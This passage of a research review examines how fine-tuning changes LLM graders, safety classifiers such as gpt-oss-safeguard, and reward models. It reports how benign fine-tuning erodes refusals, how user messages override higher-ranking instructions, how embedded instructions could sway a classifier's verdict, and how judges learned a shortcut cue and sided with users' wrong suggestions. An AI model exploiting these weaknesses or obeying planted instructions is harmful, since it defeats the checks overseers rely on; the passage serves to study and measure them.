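The lenient preamble gives the clearest sign that the tuned models still responded to instructions. It left all of them too generous, by 1.0 to 4.4 points on average. Qwen3-Coder-30B's error rose by 1.02 points on one exam and 1.81 on the other, while the other four models' errors rose by 0.05 to 0.39. The models were already slightly generous, so a push towards leniency adds to their error, but their generosity would partly cancel a similar push towards harshness. The harsh preambles may therefore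 have moved the marks more than the 0.32 figure suggests.

### A test that would separate the two readings

A legitimate change to the marking scheme would test whether a fine-tuned grader can still be told how to grade. Suppose a question is worth 12 points, 4 for loading the data and 8 for building the model, and the teacher swaps these values. The prompt would use the new values throughout, including in the breakdown of points, so that the instructions don't contradict each other. Human graders would then mark the same answers again under the new scheme.

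A student who only loaded the data should go from 4 points to 8, and one who only built the model should go from 8 to 4. The class average might not move at all, so the comparison has to be made student by student. If $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the human marks under the old and new schemes, and $m_i$ and $m'_i$ are the model's, one suitable measure is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)(m'_i - m_i)}{\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)^2}.$$

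$r$ is 1 for a grader that follows the new scheme fully and 0 for one that ignores it. If the model moved these two students by +3 and −3 points, $r$ would be (12 + 12) / 32, or 0.75.

The other half of the test makes a change that should not affect the model's marks, such as replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping the rules the same. It measures how far the marks move in either direction.

| Type of grader | Response to the new scheme ($r$) | Movement after irrelevant rewording |
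|---|---|---|
| Robust | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| No longer follows instructions | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Easily thrown off | Anywhere | Large |

Testing with the strict preamble can't distinguish between the first two rows. The same test should also be run on the untuned model, because a low $r$ after fine-tuning is a loss only if $r$ was higher before. The same design would suit safety classifiers that take a written policy as input.

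### Learning a cue instead of the task

A grader can also reach the right answers in a way that has little to do with its instructions. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step where it went wrong. One set had 311 logs from text games, each 30 steps long, in which the benchmark's creators had inserted an error to make the agent fail. Their procedure also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer for 310 of the 311 logs.

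Xu and Gao fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each to output the number of the faulty step in a log. They then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, written by another model. They changed nothing else in the log, so the correct answer stayed the same.

| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Accuracy with added reasoning |
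|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untuned | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, compared with 4.5 for the untuned 8B model. Further controls support the idea that they had learned to look for the place where the reasoning stops. Adding a generic sentence to every step after the error lowered their scores by between 1 and 59 points. Adding the same sentence to every step before the error, which left the stopping point unchanged, did not lower the scores of the two models tested. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step also made no difference.

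Even with the added reasoning, the fine-tuned 8B model was more accurate than the untuned version, so fine-tuning had still taught it something useful. The 1.5B model was close to chance before fine-tuning, so it had almost no ability to lose, and it seems to have learned little apart from the cue. Both models were still prompted to find the step with the error, but their accuracy on the original logs did not reveal that they were relying on something else.

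A shortcut of this kind would also make an exam grader insensitive to its preamble. The transfer between exams is some evidence against such a shortcut, because a cue found in only one exam would be unlikely to work on the other. The transfer doesn't rule out cues that both exams share, such as the length or tidiness of the code.

### How long a judge's training lasts

If a judge takes its standards more from its training data than from its prompt, it may need retraining when the material it grades changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges handle new questions and answers from newer models. They trained three chat models of 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct answer from two, mostly for olympiad-style mathematics problems. One set of training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems,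 and another from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

They trained each judge by SFT, by direct preference optimisation (DPO, which uses pairs of good and bad outputs) and by a mixture of the two. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when they had to judge the stronger models' answers. That drop could have another cause, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. A cleaner comparison keeps the test the same and changes only the training data:

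$$\text{Benefit of retraining} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}),$$

where $A_{\text{strong}}$ is accuracy on the stronger models' answers, and $J_{\text{strong}}$ and $J_{\text{weak}}$ are judges trained on the stronger and weaker models' answers.

There was a benefit in all nine cases. It was small after SFT and largest after DPO, where it reached 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge. The retrained judges were nearly as good as the old ones at judging the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better. Developers may not have to start from scratch. When Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further on the newer answers, two of the three nearly matched judges trained only on those answers.

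Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. Partly memorising the solutions to the training questions would produce this pattern. Habibullah and colleagues' adapters were similarly limited. On the computer vision exam, adapters trained on the other exam had an average error of 3.57 points, compared with 1.90 for adapters trained on the computer vision exam itself. A grader tuned on one year's exam may therefore need new marked examples for the next.

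## How much of the chat assistant is left in a safety classifier?

In the best-documented case, most of the chat assistant remained. OpenAI turned two of its open chat models into safety classifiers and then tested them as chat models. They kept their general knowledge and most of their safe behaviour, but on several tests they were more likely than before to let a user's message override higher-ranking instructions.

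A safety classifier, or guard model, checks the messages that enter or leave a chat system and flags those that break a policy. Developers can update and monitor a guard model separately from the assistant, which *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives as a reason for using one. Many guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training. Others read a policy from the prompt, so they are useful only if they still follow the prompt.

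### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss chat models. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about them and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that could write its own policy on posts about cheating. A traditional classifier infers the rules from labelled examples without seeing the policy, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

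OpenAI's technical report on the two classifiers, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), describes how they behave in chat. OpenAI advises against using them for chat, but tested this because anyone can download them and do so. The report gives their results next to those of the original gpt-oss models, so the comparison shows what changed in a real auxiliary model.

OpenAI discloses little about how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which it describes as an open version of the approach it developed for its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It began training that tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI says it trained the released models on examples of conflicting instructions and used no extra biological or cybersecurity data. It doesn't say how many examples it used or whether they included ordinary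 chat. Some of the assistant's behaviour may therefore have survived because OpenAI trained for it.

### Gains on the task and little change in knowledge

OpenAI's main test gave the models several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. Two other tests used F1, a score that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

| Test | 120b, before | 120b, after | 20b, before | 20b, after |
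|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several policies at once, accuracy | 32.5% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | 80.4% | 82.9% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 76.7% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| Multilingual MMLU, low reasoning effort | 74.1% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Multilingual MMLU, high reasoning effort | 81.3% | 80.9% | 75.7% | 76.8% |

On the multi-policy test, both classifiers scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, which scored 43.2%. Knowledge in 14 languages stayed about the same at high reasoning effort and improved at low effort.

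The multilingual questions had a chat format, and a program searched each written reply for the answer, so the classifiers could still answer ordinary questions in a readable form. But this is a much easier test of instruction following than IFEval, for which OpenAI gives no scores. OpenAI also reports no tests of the models' tone or self-description, so the effect of fine-tuning on their default character is unknown.

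### Mixed changes in refusals

OpenAI tested chat safety on long conversations that resemble real use. The scores below are the share of replies that did not break its content policies, for six of the eleven categories.

| Category | 120b, before | 120b, after | 20b, before | 20b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 95.0% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 91.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
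| Threatening hate | 89.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 79.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Personal data | 88.8% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 96.7% |

OpenAI calls the losses minor and says the classifiers generally perform on par with the originals. That is fair for the average, which fell by 3.2 points for the 120b model and 2.2 for the 20b, but each model did worse in nine of the eleven categories. In the self-harm intent category, the 120b model's unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

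These scores measure whether the output is harmful, not whether the model refuses. A classifier that answered a dangerous request with the label "violation" would pass, even though it no longer behaved like an assistant. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the assistant's refusal behavior is left.

On prompts designed to get around refusals, the 120b model did as well as the original or slightly better, while the 20b model lost 0.7 to 4.4 points.

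### Harmless training often weakens refusals much more

Other models have lost far more from training on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that a chat model complied with more harmful requests after training on an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful examples.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this effect across four chat models and five subjects, using one pass of LoRA training. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests.

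| Model | Rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on maths did little damage here, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The subject of the training data alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and so is any single test of refusals. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 79.5% of the requests in one set but only 22.1% in another.

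The losses were also large in customer support. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026), Choudhari and Singh trained chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages about bookings. The share of harmful requests that the models strongly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits on average. The damage was worst when the training messages still contained personal data, and some of those models also revealed such data when answering unrelated philosophical questions.

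A general safety test can miss damage in the task a model was fine-tuned for. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But the share of its answers that showed bias, for example by citing sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8% on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending. *Privacy Collapse*, by Goel, Emde and colleagues, reports a similar gap in six models that still did well on standard safety tests but shared private information inappropriately.

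### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising that they are harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. When all the weights were trainable, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

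They then looked for the missing refusals inside a version of the model that had received extra safety training. At each layer $\ell$, they calculated which word the model would write if it had to answer from that layer's activations. For a harmful prompt $x$, the lead of refusal over compliance was

$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t,$$

where $z_\ell(x)_t$ is the score of token $t$, $R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $C$ a set typical of compliance. Before fine-tuning, the lead became positive in the late layers. Afterwards the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the lead stayed negative.

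Ten safety examples then brought the rate of unsafe answers down to 0%. This suggests displacement, as did the quick recovery that Zheng and colleagues found, though the same caveat about refusing too much applies. Guo and colleagues also restored 96.9% of the lead by copying in the original model's final-layer activations, but this is weaker evidence about where the damage began, because those activations almost directly determine the first word of the answer.

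Training for five passes over the same 100 examples cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, so less aggressive training might have preserved more refusals.

For a safety classifier, recognising harm matters more than refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in audio models but preserved their detection of harm. A fine-tuned model could therefore still be a good classifier even if it has become a worse assistant.

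This may also help explain why gpt-oss-safeguard lost so little. It was trained to reason about harm, which was probably more relevant than training on booking messages or code would have been. But it also differs from the smaller models in size, training method and data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data, and its results can't separate the effects of these differences.

### The ranking of instructions

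A chat model may receive conflicting instructions from several parties. The instruction hierarchy is a rule for deciding which to follow. In OpenAI's version, system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and the output of tools such as a search engine.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule as a process of narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the replies that the higher-ranking messages still allow, and $C_i$ the replies that satisfy the next message. Then

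$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. The model can still answer in French if the user asks, but it should ignore a request for the PIN because that conflicts with the system message.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) notes that the original gpt-oss models had already learned this ranking of instructions. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-safeguard on it, using conflicts between system, developer and user messages. Even so, most of the scores fell, meaning that the model kept to the higher-ranking instruction in a smaller share of attempts.

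| Test | 120b, before | 120b, after | 20b, before | 20b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Resist a user's attempt to take over the reply | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Avoid a phrase, system against user | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Avoid a phrase, developer against user | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Protect a password, system against user | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
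| Protect a password, developer against user | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

For the phrase and password tests, OpenAI's report labels the last column as the 120b classifier, which already has its own column. The last column's figures must belong to the 20b classifier, since they follow those of the original 20b model.

The 120b classifier became much better at keeping its system prompt secret, and both classifiers still protected passwords well. The clearest losses, 10 to 22 points, were in avoiding an arbitrary phrase such as "access granted". The fine-tuned 20b model broke the developer's ban on a phrase in more than half of the attempts.

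OpenAI offers no explanation and says more research is needed. One possibility is that a model can recognise that a password needs protecting without relying much on the instruction, but only the instruction makes a harmless phrase forbidden. In that case, the cause could be weaker instruction following in general. *IH-Challenge* warns that the two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. A control in which the user never asks for the phrase would help separate them, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

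Targeted training can improve how well a model follows the ranking. When Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a program could grade, its score on conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The model also became slightly worse at chat, with its win rate against OpenAI's o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

### When the text to be judged contains instructions

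The ranking of developer messages above user messages matters most for a classifier. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes the official prompt layout for gpt-oss-safeguard, which puts the policy in the developer message and the text to be judged in the user message. The classifier therefore has to judge user messages instead of treating them as requests, which is what a chat model has learned to do.

If a forum post asks for a poem, a safety classifier should return a verdict on the post, but a model that has kept too much of the assistant's usual behaviour might write the poem. A post might also contain an instruction about the verdict, and following it would defeat the purpose of the check. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) compares the behaviour a developer wants to a function in a computer program. The high-ranking message defines the function, and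 the low-ranking text is only its input.

Chat models have no strict barrier between the policy and the post. The model converts both into the same kind of vectors and processes them together, so the markers around each message are only signals that it has learned to use. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that such markers can't enforce the separation, though a design that processes trusted and untrusted text separately could. *Position, Role or Label?* cites experiments in which attacks that exploited confusion between roles succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models.

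The best measured evidence for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from the takeover and phrase tests, in which a user's message got the model to write something a higher-ranking message had forbidden. The original models also failed some of these tests, so fine-tuning made an existing weakness worse. But the tests counted forbidden phrases in a chat where the model had no policy to apply, so they don't show how often instructions inside a text would change the model's verdict on it. Measuring that would require adding instructions to texts with known labels and counting the verdicts that changed.

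Making a classifier less responsive to all instructions would be a poor solution, because it might then ignore a new policy, as some fine-tuned judges ignored new criteria. A classifier that only reads the activations of a frozen chat model can't write a poem if the text asks for one, though the text could still influence its score.

### Following a new policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-oss-safeguard applies policies it has never seen. Each of the 1,000 test conversations had three policies written for it. The easiest had about 16 independent rules, the next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed its rules in invented concepts. A model had to name every rule the conversation broke and no others. In a second version of the test, it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted for it.

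| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The classifier can still apply a written rule, including one with an exception, but it does badly when it has to work out for itself how a large number of rules interact. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the original gpt-oss, so fine-tuning may not have caused this weakness. OpenAI's own multi-policy test did include the original, and its results suggest that fine-tuning made the model better at handling several policies at once.

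*SafePro* (2026) also found that general models prompted to act as safety judges identified unsafe professional tasks more accurately than the 20b classifier did. That classifier did much better than Qwen3Guard, which applies a predefined policy.

### Training a finished guard model on ordinary instructions

A developer may also train a finished guard model further, for example to adapt it to a new field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) further trained three guard models for three passes each on 2,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then gave the models 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for words typical of refusal or compliance, counting replies that matched neither as ambiguous.

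| Guard model | Refusals, before | Refusals, after | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

With 20 prompts, each reply counts for five percentage points, so LlamaGuard-3's rise reflects only two replies. A bigger problem is that guard models are meant to label requests, not refuse them. A correct label with none of the expected words would count as ambiguous, which may explain why 90% of LlamaGuard-3's replies were counted that way before any further training.

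Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to specialisation. They suggest that a guard model encodes harmfulness in a few directions in its activations, which is efficient but makes the encoding easy to destroy. Their measurements fit this idea only loosely. In WildGuard, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each group, rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, even as refusals fell.

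In Granite Guardian, the same measure fell to exactly zero, as did the distance between the two groups and the similarity to the original activations. Ordinary forgetting would rarely produce exact zeros on all three, but a numerical fault that left the model with zero or invalid activations would. The result needs repeating before anyone treats it as typical.

The evidence of damage is somewhat better for WildGuard. After further training, its rate of unsafe replies on four larger sets of harmful requests rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. But this test also treated the guard model as a chat assistant. Testing whether it had become a worse guard would have required comparing its labels with the correct ones before and after the training, counting both the harmful texts it missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

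## What does a reward model keep when it no longer writes text?

Graders and safety classifiers usually write their verdicts, so a tester can still ask them an ordinary question. A standard reward model outputs only a number, so it can't answer. It can still keep part of the chat model it came from, as a tendency to score some answers above others. Some skills from assistant training carry over into those scores. Differences in values that date from pretraining also carry over, at least for one-word answers.

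### From text to a single score

A chat model's output layer turns the activations at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so its output layer has that many rows. In a reward model, as *reward-lens* (2026) describes it, a single row takes their place. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = w^{\top} h(x, y),$$

where $h(x, y)$ is the activation vector at the last token and $w$ is the new row.

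Developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one to the other. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores two points lower.

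Only the gap between the two scores matters. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves that gap unchanged, so a raw score means little by itself. Researchers studying several reward models therefore usually compare their rankings.

As in SFT, the loss has no term for cases missing from the data. If no pair bears on whether "freedom" or "love" is the better answer to some question, how the reward model ranks them depends on what it learned earlier and on the side effects of training on other pairs. One would expect the original model's preferences to survive in such cases.

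### What can remain of an assistant

A reward model can't speak as an assistant, but it can reward the tone, values and refusals of a particular kind of speaker. (Persona directions might also survive in its activations, which is a separate question from what its scores reward.)

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how much assistant training carries over to a reward model. They trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from either a pretrained model or its chat version. Each test item had one good response out of four, and the reward model had to score it highest, so guessing would get 25%.

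| Behaviour | Response that should score highest | From Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained → chat | From Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | The one that meets a checkable constraint | 36.2% → 44.4% | 36.2% → 44.4% |
| Helpfulness | The one that stays on topic | 83.2% → 90.7% | 80.8% → 81.4% |
| Refusals | The one that rightly complies or declines | 82.7% → 89.6% | 83.1% → 79.8% |

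Starting from a chat model made the reward models better at recognising a response that followed its instructions. The gain was small, since eight points is only 13 of the 160 prompts in that part of the test, and all four reward models still got more than half of the 160 wrong. Judgement about refusals improved with Llama's assistant training but got worse with Qwen's, so a chat model isn't the better starting point for every behaviour.

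Weaknesses seem to carry over too. Reward models that started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B scored 89.8% on refusals, while those that started from the version after preference training scored 86.0%. Malik and colleagues note that these differences match the abilities of the chat models.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Values are harder to test than skills because there is no correct answer to score against. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and attached each token in the vocabulary in turn as the complete response. Then they sorted all the tokens by score, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, the top token is certain to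 be the model's highest-scoring single-token answer.

Two of the ten reward models examined came from the same developer. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "love" 4.34, both near the top. The one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, with "LOVE" only 0.11 points behind.

This first study gave fairly weak evidence that the starting model was responsible. The starting model alone accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the reward models' rankings differed. But models with similar positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, also ranked tokens similarly, and accounting for this removed nearly all of the starting model's effect. In the best-fitting regression, the starting model had a weight of 0.05 and leaderboard position had a weight of 0.69.

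### Agency and communion in ten public models

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the contrast more systematically. It used the same ten public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models, and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

The answers were nouns from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

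When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when it asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) were between 0.40 and 0.43, usually considered small to medium. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the group with the higher average would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

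The Llama-based models had more agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens than the Gemma-based models did, but they still had more communion words than agency words. On average, their top ten included 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words, compared with zero and five for the Gemma-based models.

The reversal distinguishes a value from a general tendency to rank certain words highly. It was less consistent with a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as expected if the models' values really differed. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions.

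Size could explain some of this, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and the Llama-based ones had at most 8 billion. The developers also used different data and methods. To rule out these explanations, the team had to examine the original models and then train its own reward models.

### The difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues first checked the probabilities that the chat models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns as answers. The same pattern, including the reversal, appeared in both models and in their pretrained versions. The pretrained versions have had no assistant training, so at least part of the difference predates the assistant persona.

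They then expressed the difference between the two chat models as if it were a reward. When developers train a model $\pi_1$ to earn a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on its KL divergence from the original, the ideal result is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

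$$r(x, y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}.$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the same prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The formula gives an implicit reward, which is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama if someone had trained Gemma on it.

In practice the formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, because a ratio between two tiny probabilities can be huge. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's, the mixture-weighted score is

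$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p).$$

The paper gives scores but not the probabilities behind them. The probabilities below are invented to show how scores of that size can arise.

| Answer | Gemma, $p$ | Llama, $q$ | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 42% | +2.13 | +0.50 | +0.504 |
| "Love" | 40% | 8% | −1.61 | −0.39 | −0.386 |
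| A junk token | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | +6.91 | Almost 0 | |

Other probabilities would fit equally well. For example, 1% and 29% would also give "Freedom" a score of about 0.50.

Of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest. The lowest was a pair of asterisks, which marks bold text, so the score reflects differences in formatting as well as in values. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

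To check that the score can detect a change in values, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When the prompts used the chat template from training, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

The implicit reward is best read as describing how two models differ, not as predicting how a reward model built on either will behave. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that implicit rewards tend to generalise worse than rewards from a trained scoring layer, even when both use the same data, loss and starting model.

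### How much preference data removes it?

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues used LoRA to train reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

During training on Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, as each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The rankings then settled, and the rest of the training didn't close the gap.

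The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. The team estimates that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Their largest run used only an eighth of the about 850,000 pairs in Unified Feedback, so a full run might have removed more of the difference. LoRA may also have helped preserve the inherited values, since it generally changed models less than ordinary fine-tuning did in the comparisons by Shi and colleagues.

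Two other results suggest that training on a large dataset doesn't always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

In the other result, two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers had used a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) that keeps the original text output alongside the new score during training. The new scoring row starts with random values, and training it can distort what the model learned earlier. To prevent this, the method trains on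 a weighted average of the preference loss and a second loss that preserves the ability to generate text.

A second loss that protects the model's general abilities could easily protect its values too. Christian and colleagues consider this plausible but didn't train the same models with and without that loss to test it.

### From one word to a full response

Reward models normally score responses of many sentences, so a one-word reply to a question about the greatest thing ever is an unusual input. Scores on such inputs can depend heavily on the wording around them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a test of moral judgement in which five reward models scored short items as replies to a fixed yes-or-no question and got 42% to 59% right. They got 69% to 79% right with an instruction that suited the task.

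The 54 prompts reduce this risk for the agency and communion result, but they are all close variants of one question. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found phrases such as "authentic Love". But its searches for two- and three-token answers used only a Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether a Llama-based model would differ.

Malik and colleagues provide better evidence about full responses. They had reward models rank replies by eight chat models to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favoured replies from the model they were built on, or from its family. Preference data also affected the rankings, as reward models trained on Tülu data ranked Tülu's replies higher. But reward models trained on the same data still leaned towards their own starting models. Reward models therefore inherit some preference among full responses, although a familiar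 writing style could explain it without any shared values.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity to style more directly. For 4,800 full responses, they calculated how much more likely each response was under one chat model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They suspect the correlations come from the preference data, much of which chat models wrote. Their design can't separate that explanation from the possibility that reward models inherit the sensitivity from the models they were fine-tuned from.

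Two reward models shared a training pipeline but had different starting models. On questions it could otherwise get right, the Qwen-based model sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% of the time, compared with 31% for the Llama-based one. It also sided with correct suggestions more often (96% against 89%). The difference looks more like better judgement than a less agreeable character.

Chat models that still write text offer a partial parallel. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on two sets of feedback with two methods, then asked them how a speaker would describe something like a friend's bad cake. The balance between honesty and kindness shifted most in the first quarter of training. The starting model appeared to affect the final balance more than the feedback or the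 method did. However, the models gave multiple-choice answers, so these results don't settle the question about long responses either.

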